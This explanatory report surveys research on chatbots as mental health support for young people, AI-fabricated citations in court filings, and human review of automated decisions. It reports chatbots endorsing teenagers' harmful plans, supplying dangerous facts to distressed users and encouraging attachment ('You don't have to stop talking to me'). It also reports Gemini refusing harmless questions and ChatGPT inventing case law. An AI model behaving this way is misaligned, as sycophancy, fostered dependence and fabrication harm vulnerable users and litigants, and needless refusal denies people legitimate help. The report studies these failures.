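*Challenges in Implementing a Mobile AI Chatbot Intervention for Depression Among Youth* (Fujita, Yano and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that the researchers had to end early. The participants were young people in Japan on waiting lists for psychiatric care, who are close to the group that matters most here. Kuta and colleagues note that a 2025 review of chatbot trials in young people included only three studies of generative systems.

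Most earlier work with young people tested scripted chatbots such as Woebot. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* describes one trial in which Woebot reduced depression more than a self-help e-book over two weeks, and another in which it did no worse than a clinician-led therapy group over four weeks. These results are encouraging for the exercises Woebot taught, but its safety record is a poor guide to ChatGPT's because a scripted chatbot has little ability to generate dangerous replies of its own.

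### Tests with invented patients

In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) described people with different conditions and asked language models questions such as whether they would be willing to work closely with the person. The models showed more stigma towards people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence than towards people with depression. The researchers also wrote messages that suggested suicidal thoughts, delusions or other symptoms. Human therapists responded to these appropriately 93% of the time, and the models less than 80%.

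Some of those messages combined a sign of despair with a request for facts that could put the person in danger, and several chatbots supplied the facts. A search engine might do so too, but a therapist would connect the despair to the request and ask what was going on. The models included GPT-4o and others from 2024, so the exact rates are out of date.

*Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (2025), by McBain and colleagues at RAND, examined how chatbots respond to direct questions about suicide. Thirteen clinicians sorted 30 questions into five levels of risk, and the researchers put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the lowest-risk questions and never directly answered the highest-risk ones. But the chatbots did not reliably distinguish the levels in between, and Gemini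 often declined even harmless questions. The researchers used small or older versions, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (2025), Boston psychiatrist Andrew Clark tested whether ten therapy and companion chatbots would resist a teenager's bad ideas. He posed as three troubled teenagers who proposed things like dropping out of school or avoiding all human contact for a month. The chatbots endorsed 19 of 60 proposals, and no chatbot opposed every proposal. Such sycophancy can be especially harmful to distressed teenagers. The sample was small, however, with one psychiatrist playing all three teenagers.

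Newer versions of ChatGPT seem better at refusing dangerous requests. In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds and judged more than half of 1,200 ChatGPT replies harmful. OpenAI responded that conversations can move into sensitive territory and that its work was "ongoing", according to FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds*. A year later, Common Sense Media's testers found that ChatGPT generally withheld help with dangerous requests. The two groups used different prompts, so the comparison is rough.

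In October 2025, OpenAI also reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of the company's difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. It is probably easier to train a chatbot to refuse a dangerous request than to notice danger in a message that requests nothing, and Common Sense Media's results are consistent with this.

A product designed for therapy isn't necessarily safer. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* rates Wysa, a popular therapy app, an unacceptable risk because it missed signs of psychiatric emergencies and had no human oversight. Two other apps, Earkick and Youper, disappeared from app stores during the testing without warning users or referring them elsewhere, whereas a therapist who closes a practice is expected to help patients find other care.

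Empathy is also a poor guide to the quality of a chatbot's counselling. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) reports that researchers scored a chatbot's sessions on a scale for human therapists. The chatbot did well on empathy but struggled to adapt its techniques to the individual.

### Long conversations and dependence

In November 2025, Common Sense Media and a Stanford laboratory tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI as sources of mental health support for teenagers. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) reports that the chatbots often gave appropriate answers to clear, brief prompts. In longer conversations their performance "degraded dramatically" because they lost track of the problem and missed clues the teenager had given. OpenAI has since added its safety summaries, but the 2026 tests weren't designed to isolate their effect.

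A teenager may also come to depend on a chatbot, even if it never says anything dangerous. The best experiment on dependence again involved adults. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation for four weeks (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). Those who used the chatbot most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable by the end. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

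In its October tests, Common Sense Media found little change in how ChatGPT talked about its relationship with teenagers. When a tester mentioned that friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it gave the same reply as before the launch, "You don't have to stop talking to me." ChatGPT reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult when another person seemed to pose a risk, but rarely when the concern was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT. Break reminders appeared twice in nearly 2,000 prompts.

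All of this evidence concerns how chatbots reply and how users feel. The trials measured symptoms over weeks or months and were far too small to show whether chatbots change the number of suicide attempts. The families' lawsuits describe individual cases, which can't show whether attempts are more or less common among teenagers who use chatbots.

### Why the results point in different directions

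A chatbot can improve the average user's mood and still fail the few who are in danger. Trials are good at detecting the improvement but poor at detecting those failures. Even if none of the 106 Therabot users in a trial had come to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could have been nearly 3%. Simulated tests are better at finding failures but understate the benefits, because they use deliberately difficult messages and don't count the ordinary conversations that help.

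Supervision accounts for much of the rest. Staff corrected Therabot's bad replies, so the trial measured the chatbot and its staff together. Nobody corrects the girl's chatbot. Wysa did badly without human oversight, and Kuta and colleagues found no clear advantage for the specialised app, so supervision probably matters more than whether a company built the product for therapy.

The trials studied adults who had decided to seek help and could leave when they liked, which limits what they can show about a 15-year-old. She may be more impulsive, more trusting of the chatbot and dependent on the adults she is hiding from, so the simulated tests are more relevant to her than the trials. The evidence therefore reasonably supports Jacobson's argument for adults with depression who use a supervised product, and Hillman's for teenagers in acute danger who use an unsupervised one.

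### How the American Psychological Association reads the evidence

In a June 2025 advisory on AI and adolescents, the association warned that young people are less likely than adults to question a chatbot's accuracy or motives. It asked companies to make sure that simulated relationships don't displace real ones. In a November 2025 advisory, it told people not to rely on generative chatbots and wellness apps for mental health in place of a qualified professional, because neither the evidence nor the regulation was good enough to ensure users' safety. It also called for randomised trials and longer follow-up.

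Vaile Wright, who oversees health care innovation at the association, told reporters that chatbots based on science, built with experts and monitored by humans could help people before they reach a crisis, but added, "That's not what's on the commercial market currently", according to Newsday.

The association represents a profession that chatbots might partly replace, but its advice is consistent with the trial data. The advisories don't estimate whether a teenager without a therapist would be worse off with a chatbot or with no help.

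### A trial that could settle it

A decisive trial would enrol teenagers waiting for treatment and randomly give half of them a chatbot that had passed a crisis-referral test and could transfer them to a person. The other half would receive usual care and a crisis-line number. Researchers would follow both groups for a year and count suicide attempts, emergency visits and contacts with a human who could help.

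To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

participants, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares who attempt suicide in the two groups. Suppose that 10% of those without the chatbot would attempt suicide within the year and that the chatbot would reduce this to 7.5%. The trial would need about 2,000 teenagers in each group, or nearly 20 times as many people in total as the Therabot study. A trial that counted deaths would be impractical. At a rate of 10 deaths per 100,000 teenagers a year, detecting even a halving would take about 470,000 in each group.

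Many people in a trial's comparison group would use a chatbot anyway, since nearly a fifth of the young people McBain and colleagues surveyed had already asked one for mental health advice. Researchers couldn't realistically forbid this, so they would have to record it and enrol more people to detect the smaller difference between the groups.

An ethics board could approve such a trial if experts were unsure which group would do better and nobody lost care they would otherwise have received. Staff would have to watch for danger, as Therabot's staff did, but then the trial would not show how safe the chatbot is without supervision. The trial could therefore reduce supervision in stages. Staff would start by reading every conversation and recording each reply they had to correct. Once corrections became rare enough, they would read only flagged conversations and a random sample.

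Requiring parental consent for every participant would exclude from the trial teenagers who are hiding their distress from their parents or are in danger from them. American research rules let an ethics board waive parental permission when it would not protect the child, as long as another safeguard replaces it. An independent clinician could provide that safeguard.

A narrower experiment would be quicker and raise fewer ethical problems. When a teenage user shows clear signs of danger, a company could randomly show either the current referral or an immediate offer to connect them to a crisis counsellor, with the chatbot staying in the conversation until someone answers. Every teenager would get at least the current level of protection. The company and the crisis line could then compare how many teenagers in each group reached a person. This would show whether a handover works better than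 a phone number, but not whether teenagers are better off with chatbots at all. Outside researchers would need the company's cooperation to check the result, and Common Sense Media has asked OpenAI for that kind of access.

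## How AI performs in legal work, and what courts have done about false citations

Opponents and judges have reason to check a legal brief, while a teenager's conversation with a chatbot usually stays private, so the public record of AI's mistakes is much fuller for court filings than for counselling. People who have studied that record disagree about who or what is to blame. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist who keeps the best-known database of these cases, calls hallucinations "mostly a technical issue" that better tools can partly fix (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Judges usually blame whoever signed the filing without checking it. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, blames both the tools and the price of lawyers. She wrote that people who can't afford a lawyer naturally turn to cheap AI tools, and "it is a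 scandal that so many have been betrayed by them" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### From Mata v. Avianca to 2,334 cases

In 2023, lawyers for a man suing the airline Avianca used ChatGPT to help them oppose a motion to dismiss his injury claim. They said their research subscription gave them little access to federal cases, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*. Their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When Avianca's lawyers and the court questioned these decisions, the man's lawyers defended them and supplied copies, which ChatGPT had also made up. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He punished them mainly for continuing to defend the decisions after they were questioned.

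Castel attached one of the fake opinions to his ruling as an example. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal research services, then loaded the opinion's full text into their databases, with links to other fake cases. Both services removed it within days.

Charlotin started his database in April 2025 because he could find little data on how common the problem was. By the end of that year it held 712 decisions, about 90% of them from 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). On 23 November 2026 it held 2,334 decisions.

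Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the version of 10 October. Of its 1,492 American entries, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Most entries don't identify the AI tool used. ChatGPT is the most common among those that do, but 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers.

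The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. An entry may record a fine or only a warning. The database leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed, that an opponent let pass, or that a judge ignored without comment. Coverage is better in the United States, where court records are easier to search.

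The total can't be turned into an error rate because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. If twice as many people used AI and each filing became half as likely to contain a fake case, the count would stay the same. American federal trial courts alone receive several hundred thousand new cases a year, which is why Charlotin can say, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

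The count now seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better models, but delays in recording probably explain some of the fall. The total grew by 150 between the October version and Robert's article, but only 117 entries date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older decisions. Judges may also have stopped writing about the problem because it no longer surprises them.

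### What courts did in 2026

The largest American award against lawyers in the database, $110,204, comes from *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* in Oregon. According to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*, it consists of a $15,500 penalty and the other side's legal fees. The out-of-state lawyer had to pay most of it, but the local lawyer also had to pay more than $14,000 because he had not taken a meaningful part in the case. The lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law those cases had supposedly supported, which the judge called a cover-up. He also dismissed the claims permanently, which punished the clients as well as the lawyers.

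In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit fined two lawyers $15,000 each, ordered them to pay their opponents' fees and double costs, and referred them for possible discipline. Other courts have temporarily barred lawyers from practising. Nebraska suspended a lawyer in 2026, a federal judge in Alabama barred one from his district for three months, and the Ninth Circuit suspended lawyers from practice before it for six months in *Lnu v. Blanche*. The Ninth Circuit said it might have been more lenient if the lawyers had admitted using AI when they first corrected the brief.

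Some courts now want filers to confirm in advance that their citations are accurate. In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court amended its rules so that filings must include a verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that Texas has proposed that whoever signs a filing should vouch for its citations, quotations and descriptions of holdings. California's SB 574, which Governor Newsom signed in September, will require lawyers to verify each citation personally once it takes effect. The Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for AI but rejected it. Lawyers already vouch for their filings when they sign them, so a new rule mainly adds a reminder, which could help a self-represented person who doesn't know that chatbots invent cases.

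### Whether penalties deter

There is no good evidence that penalties deter lawyers from filing false citations. Cases involving lawyers multiplied after *Mata*, even though the fine made news around the world. But lawyers' use of AI was also growing quickly. The fall in 2026 coincided with larger penalties, but also with changes in the models.

The typical penalty is much smaller than the famous ones. By Vaquill's count, only 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers record a payment of more than a dollar, with a median of $3,000, and 116 record a professional sanction. If a lawyer thinks a fake citation has a 1 in 20 chance of costing him $3,000, the expected cost is $150. Many lawyers charge more than that for half an hour, and checking a long brief takes longer. Getting caught would also hurt his reputation. Opponents now have more reason to look for false citations, because courts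 increasingly make the offender pay for the time they spent. They may still have trouble collecting. A New York lawyer whom a judge ordered to pay nearly $39,000 had given the lawyers who exposed him the "runaround", according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

Knowing the risk doesn't always prevent false citations. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case in which opponents pointed out fabricated quotations in a brief. The next day, the lawyer responsible filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases in place. Brinsa reports that he chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and that the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

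Researchers could use Florida's rule to measure whether such rules deter false citations. They could take random samples of filings from before and after the rule took effect, do the same in a state with no such rule, and look up every citation. If false citations fell faster in Florida, the rule probably helped. A count of published decisions can't show this, because a new rule may also lead judges to catch and report more of the errors that remain.

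### How often the tools are wrong

The figure lawyers quote most often for AI hallucinations is out of date. It comes from a 2024 test by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers from legal research products. These products search a legal database before answering, and some of their makers had advertised them as free of hallucinations.

For *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), researchers at Princeton gave 92 drafting requests to eight ChatGPT models and looked up more than 8,000 citations. They chose models that had been the default for free users, so the results are relevant to people like the tenant. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or if its name and reference belonged to different cases. The rate was around 25% for early models and 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to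 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025, which shows that a newer model can be worse. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1, so the test neither confirms nor refutes Charlotin's view that newer models explain the fall in 2026.

Small rates matter because briefs contain many citations. If each citation has an independent probability $p$ of being false, the chance that a brief with $n$ citations contains at least one false one is

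$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If 1% of citations are false, a brief with 30 citations has a 26% chance of containing at least one false citation. At GPT-4o's best rate the chance is 31%, and at GPT-5.1's it is 87%. Keeping the chance below 5% would require a rate under about 0.17%. These figures assume that errors are independent. Real errors tend to cluster, so fewer briefs would contain false citations, but those briefs would contain more of them. A Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, according to Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*.

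Retrieving legal texts before answering reduces AI systems' errors but doesn't eliminate them. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight systems that work this way on questions about the GDPR and a national civil code. They split each answer into claims and compared these with a reference answer. The best system, built on GPT-5, made at least one unsupported claim in 8% of answers about the civil code and 20% of answers about the GDPR. The worst did so in nearly half. These rates are rough, because a stricter measure that should count only some of the same errors sometimes gives a higher figure. Questions written from an ordinary citizen's point of view generally produced more errors than those written from a legal expert's.

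Demir tested what models do when the correct legal holding isn't among their options. The test used 5,314 passages in which a court cites a case and the model must choose what that case held. In 1,670 of them, he replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case and made "none of these" the right answer. Six language models wrongly picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those items. A different kind of model, which returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, did so in 30%, but it abstained on 26% of the questions where the correct holding was listed. Demir mostly tested cheap models at low reasoning settings, so the strongest current systems may do better. The tenant could easily run into this problem, since there may be no precedent that supports his defence.

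### Comparisons with lawyers

Those tests didn't compare AI with lawyers, but Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, did so in October 2025, using about 200 American legal research questions. Graders scored each answer on whether it was correct, whether it cited valid and relevant authority, and whether a lawyer could pass it on to a client. ChatGPT and three products built for lawyers scored between 74% and 78% overall, while lawyers working without AI scored 69%. The legal products scored higher than ChatGPT on their sources. These results suggest that AI can match lawyers on self-contained research questions. But vendors could choose whether to take part, and the questions included the relevant facts, whereas a client may not mention the most important one.

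In a 2025 experiment, Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues had 127 law students complete six realistic assignments, some with OpenAI's o1-preview, some with Vincent AI (a legal product that retrieves sources), and some without AI. Both tools made students faster on most tasks and improved the quality of their work. Students using o1-preview introduced some hallucinations, while those using Vincent AI made about as many such errors as students without AI. Retrieval therefore seems to work fairly well for trained readers, but the tenant doesn't have that training.

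A whole brief is harder to score. Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, tested models on briefs based on real cases. Hicks (2026) explains in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that had been set aside. A lawyer might notice a damaging concession, but people representing themselves could easily miss it.

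### What automatic checking can catch

Software can detect an invented case by looking it up. CourtListener, a free archive run by the non-profit Free Law Project, lets anyone look up a single citation and lets developers check a whole brief against more than 18 million citations. Checking whether a real case supports the argument is harder. According to Demir, 933 of the 2,203 matters then in Charlotin's database involved a real authority cited for something it did not support.

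Liu and colleagues measured how well AI agents find such errors. They took excerpts from appellate briefs filed before ChatGPT existed, planted mistakes in half of them, and added some false case summaries written by language models. They tested an agent built on GPT-5 that could search legal databases and read opinions. The table combines its results with Hicks's advice on how to catch each kind of mistake.

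| Mistake | What can catch it | Share the GPT-5 agent found |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case, or a name that doesn't match the reference | Citation lookup | more than 80% |
| Altered quotation | Comparison with the opinion | 95% |
| Real case misdescribed | Careful reading of the case | 83% |
| Wrong page number | A source with official page numbers | 53% |
| Case later overturned | A citator, which tracks how later courts treated a case | not tested |
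| Harmful concession or missing argument | A lawyer who knows the client | not tested |

Overall the agent found 84% of the planted errors. If it did as well on real briefs and the filer fixed everything it caught, the chance of a false citation in the 30-citation brief would fall from 26% to about 5%. But only 41% of the passages it flagged were wrong, and that share would be lower in real briefs with fewer errors. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, raised far fewer false alarms (76% of its flags were correct) but found only 63% of the errors.

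Many false alarms came from gaps in free databases. The GPT-5 agent flagged a quarter of the genuine citations missing from CourtListener, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged two-thirds of them. A lawyer with a Westlaw subscription can check a flagged citation there, but the tenant may delete a good authority because he can't confirm it. Canada reduces this problem with CanLII, a free database that covers all its courts and is largely complete for decisions since 2001.

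A citation checker also won't detect invented facts. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer whose appeal in a murder case included police testimony that ChatGPT had made up, as The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports. Someone has to read the trial record to catch that kind of error.

### Avatars, judges and machine evidence

In March 2025 Jerome Dewald, who was representing himself in an employment dispute, played a video to a New York appeals court. A young man in the video began to present Dewald's argument. One of the judges asked who the man was, learned that AI had generated him, and stopped the video within seconds. Dewald had permission to play a video because he found it hard to speak at length, but he had not told the court that the speaker was an avatar. He later apologised. The judges objected to being misled and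 did not consider whether the argument had merit.

Adam Unikowsky, a lawyer who argues before the US Supreme Court, tried a fairer test of ability that year. He gave Claude the questions the justices had asked him in a past case, and rated its answers highly. This was one lawyer's opinion of the answers in one case, and the justices could not follow up on them. An advocate also has to decide what the client can safely concede. A court can discipline a human advocate who lies to it.

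Judges have made the same mistakes as lawyers. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. After Senator Chuck Grassley questioned them, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both said the drafts had gone out without the usual checks. A fabricated citation from a judge is more dangerous than one from a lawyer, because other courts may follow it. Lawyers' errors can also end up in a court's order. In 2025 a Georgia appeals court threw out a divorce order that relied on nonexistent cases. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order for the judge to sign.

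Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, which the judiciary published for comment in August 2025, would require a party offering machine-generated evidence without an expert witness to meet the standard for expert testimony. The party would have to show that the output rests on sufficient data and that a reliable method was reliably applied to the case. The rule would exempt simple scientific instruments. On the usual timetable, it could take effect no earlier than December 2027.

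The rule would not affect citations, because they are part of a legal argument rather than evidence. It could help the warehouse worker if she sued in federal court and her employer offered her productivity score as proof that she was slow. The employer would have to show that the software worked reliably for her, which would be difficult if her scanner was faulty. Critics worry that the rule would encourage parties to offer machine output without an expert whom the other side can question.

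### The tenant's defence

A court would probably treat the tenant more gently than it would a lawyer. In an early 2026 snapshot of Charlotin's database, 28 of the 50 recent decisions involve people representing themselves, and 16 of those 28 led only to a warning. But a magistrate judge recommended permanently dismissing one person's case, and in 2023 a Maine court dismissed a self-represented litigant's complaint against the mortgage company Fannie Mae and made him pay the company's costs. A tenant could lose his home if a court threw out his defence as a similar penalty.

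*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) warns that a model may accept a user's mistaken idea of the law and build on it. This may be a bigger danger than invented cases. The tenant might ask for a defence based on his right to stop paying rent when the heating fails. Many states recognise such a defence, but some require him to have told the landlord in writing first or to pay the withheld rent into court. A sycophantic chatbot could write him a persuasive answer with genuine citations without asking whether he had done either.

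A better tool would collect details of the notice and the rent as well as the deadline. Many courts provide a standard answer form for eviction cases with boxes for common defences, and it may need no citations. The tool could fill in that form and leave out case law, as Garfield does for small debts in England. If he needed a precedent, the tool could show him the passage it relied on. Large fines for self-represented people would do little to improve his filing. Liu and colleagues warn that such fines might drive these litigants away from AI while their opponents keep using it.

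Better paperwork may not be enough to save a tenant's home. In a randomized trial in Massachusetts, published in 2013, James Greiner and colleagues offered tenants facing eviction either full representation by a lawyer or limited help, such as instruction and assistance with forms. About two-thirds of those offered a lawyer kept their homes, compared with just over a third of those offered limited help. A companion trial in another Massachusetts court found no significant difference. A chatbot that drafts a tenant's answer to an eviction suit resembles the limited help, because it doesn't negotiate with the landlord or speak for the tenant at the hearing.

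A similar trial could test the chatbot. Legal aid groups already turn away many people who qualify, so researchers could randomly offer some of the tenants among them an AI tool with a citation checker and give the rest the usual leaflets and phone numbers. Nobody would lose a lawyer because of the trial. Court records would show who answered on time, who lost by default and who received an eviction order. Researchers would also need to interview tenants afterwards, since some move out under a settlement that looks like a success in those records.

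Suppose 50% of tenants would miss the deadline without the tool and 40% would miss it with the tool. The trial would need about 385 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 30% to 35% in the share who keep their homes would require nearly 1,400 in each group. Researchers should also look up every citation in both groups' filings, because tenants without the tool will often use a chatbot anyway.

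## Whether human reviewers catch the errors of automated decisions

Many laws on automated decisions, including those in Colorado, California and Europe, rely on a human reviewer to correct at least some of the software's errors, much as the lawyers who filed invented cases were supposed to catch the software's mistakes. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks there is little evidence that reviewers can do this. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that people can't reliably do what the policies ask. A reviewer may leave the errors in place, or add new ones by overturning correct decisions.

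### When review reduces errors

Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions and gets 5% of them wrong, which is 500 errors. A reviewer checks every decision and corrects 40% of the errors, leaving 300. She also wrongly overturns 2% of the 9,500 correct decisions, which adds 190 errors. The total is then 490, ten fewer than without review.

Let $e$ be the software's error rate, $c$ the share of errors the reviewer corrects and $w$ the share of sound decisions she wrongly overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if

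$$c\,e > w\,(1-e), \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \frac{c}{w} > \frac{1-e}{e}.$$

If an automated system gets 5% of its decisions wrong, a human reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces only if she is more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a sound one. If the system gets 1% wrong, she must be more than 99 times as likely.

| Software's error rate | Errors corrected | Sound decisions overturned | Errors before review | Errors after review |
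|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 2% | 500 | 490 |
| 5% | 80% | 2% | 500 | 290 |
| 5% | 40% | 0.5% | 500 | about 348 |
| 20% | 40% | 2% | 2,000 | 1,360 |
| 1% | 40% | 2% | 100 | 258 |

A reviewer who improves a poor system makes a good one worse. She may also get worse at spotting errors as they become rarer. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

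Some errors are often worse than others, but an error count treats them all the same. Colorado's law gives people a review only of decisions that go against them, so when a reviewer wrongly reverses a decision, the mistake favours the person affected. A legislature could reasonably accept 190 undeserved reinstatements to undo 200 wrongful dismissals.

### Experiments in hiring and medicine

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people correct racially biased hiring advice. The researchers recruited 575 people in the United States online and got usable data from 528. Participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white, two were equally qualified Asian, Black or Hispanic men, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Anyone who rejected the fifth had to choose two people from one group and one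 from the other. The researchers invented the AI's recommendations, so they could control how biased the advice was.

In a hiring experiment, participants who saw no AI recommendations chose mostly white candidates for well-paid jobs 49% of the time. That rose to 75% when the AI moderately favoured white candidates, at rates taken from real language models, and fell to 25% when it favoured the other group equally strongly. It was 90% when the AI recommended only white candidates and 9% when it recommended no white candidates. In some conditions, even participants who called the recommendations poor shifted their choices towards them.

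The participants were not recruiters and no one was actually hired, so the exact figures may not carry over to a personnel office. But the study's design shows why reviewers have trouble catching bias. The four candidates were equally good, so no single recommendation looked wrong. The bias was visible only across many decisions, where counting outcomes by race would find it more reliably than careful reading, however many reviewers there were.

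Radiologists can check a suggestion against the image, but many still follow a wrong one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists were correct 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong.

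*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulation in which correct software advice made 223 health professionals far more likely to decide correctly, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were unaided. A tool that is wrong in 12 cases out of 40 would probably not stay in clinical use for long, and a more accurate one could improve decisions overall even if doctors followed all its mistakes. Automation bias therefore doesn't show that people would decide better without the software, but it does make them a weak defence against its errors.

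People can also fail to use good advice. In a 2024 experiment by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those with ordinary references, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that later studies found larger benefits when doctors were trained to use AI. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists.

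The broadest evidence is a 2024 analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results where people were better than the AI and worsen them where the AI was better. This is a problem for laws on human review, because employers have most reason to automate a decision when the software outperforms their managers.

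### Experiments in public administration

Officials have done better than the volunteers in some of these studies. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype, but the civil servants in the last experiment did not. The researchers ran that experiment shortly after the childcare-benefits scandal, which may have made the officials more cautious.

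Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, see a risk score when someone reports possible neglect or abuse. For a time, a software fault caused some scores to be miscalculated, and in 2020 Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were more likely to override those scores than correct ones. Staff also had the caller's account and the family's records, whereas many laboratory participants have only a short description.

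Results from criminal courts are less encouraging. In an online experiment on pretrial release, Green and Yiling Chen found that people who saw a risk score still predicted less accurately than the score alone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the score also widened racial disparities in some conditions. Green also cites studies in which real judges often detained people whose scores favored release, and did so more often when the defendant was Black.

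### Green's critique and the replies to it

Green's larger worry is that human review makes bad systems acceptable and creates "a false sense of security". A rule that a human must make the final decision lets an agency adopt software even if it is inaccurate or biased. When the software harms someone, the agency can blame the caseworker who approved the decision, although managers chose the software and set the caseload.

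Green's main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS at sentencing. The court had doubts about the score's accuracy and fairness, so it required written warnings and left the sentence to the judge. Green finds this reasoning incoherent. If the score may not change the sentence, there is no reason to show it to the judge, and if it may, the court should first have made sure it was good enough.

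One reply is that much of his evidence comes from volunteers deciding imaginary cases about strangers, and the example of the Allegheny staff suggests that trained people with their own information do better. Another is that an override can look like a mistake only because researchers compare it with a prediction. A judge who detains a low-scoring defendant may know about a threat to a witness. Such knowledge could explain some overrides, but it does little to explain why Black defendants are treated more harshly than others with the same scores.

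Defenders of review also value it because they think a person who can put her case to someone with authority is treated with more respect than one who receives a number, even if the outcome is the same. Green would not take away that opportunity. He wants agencies to justify in writing why they need an algorithm, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before they use it. This standard is demanding for a government and hard to apply to a warehouse, whose owner has no electorate to seek approval from. But a state could require the owner to test whether his reviewers catch errors before he relies on them. *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) similarly calls for more impact assessments.

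### Comparing people with machines

The case for automation is that people also make many errors. In a 2018 paper, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied more than 750,000 defendants in New York City, where judges had to predict who would fail to return to court. The researchers trained an algorithm on earlier cases and estimated that it could have cut missed appearances by up to 25% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 42% without increasing missed appearances.

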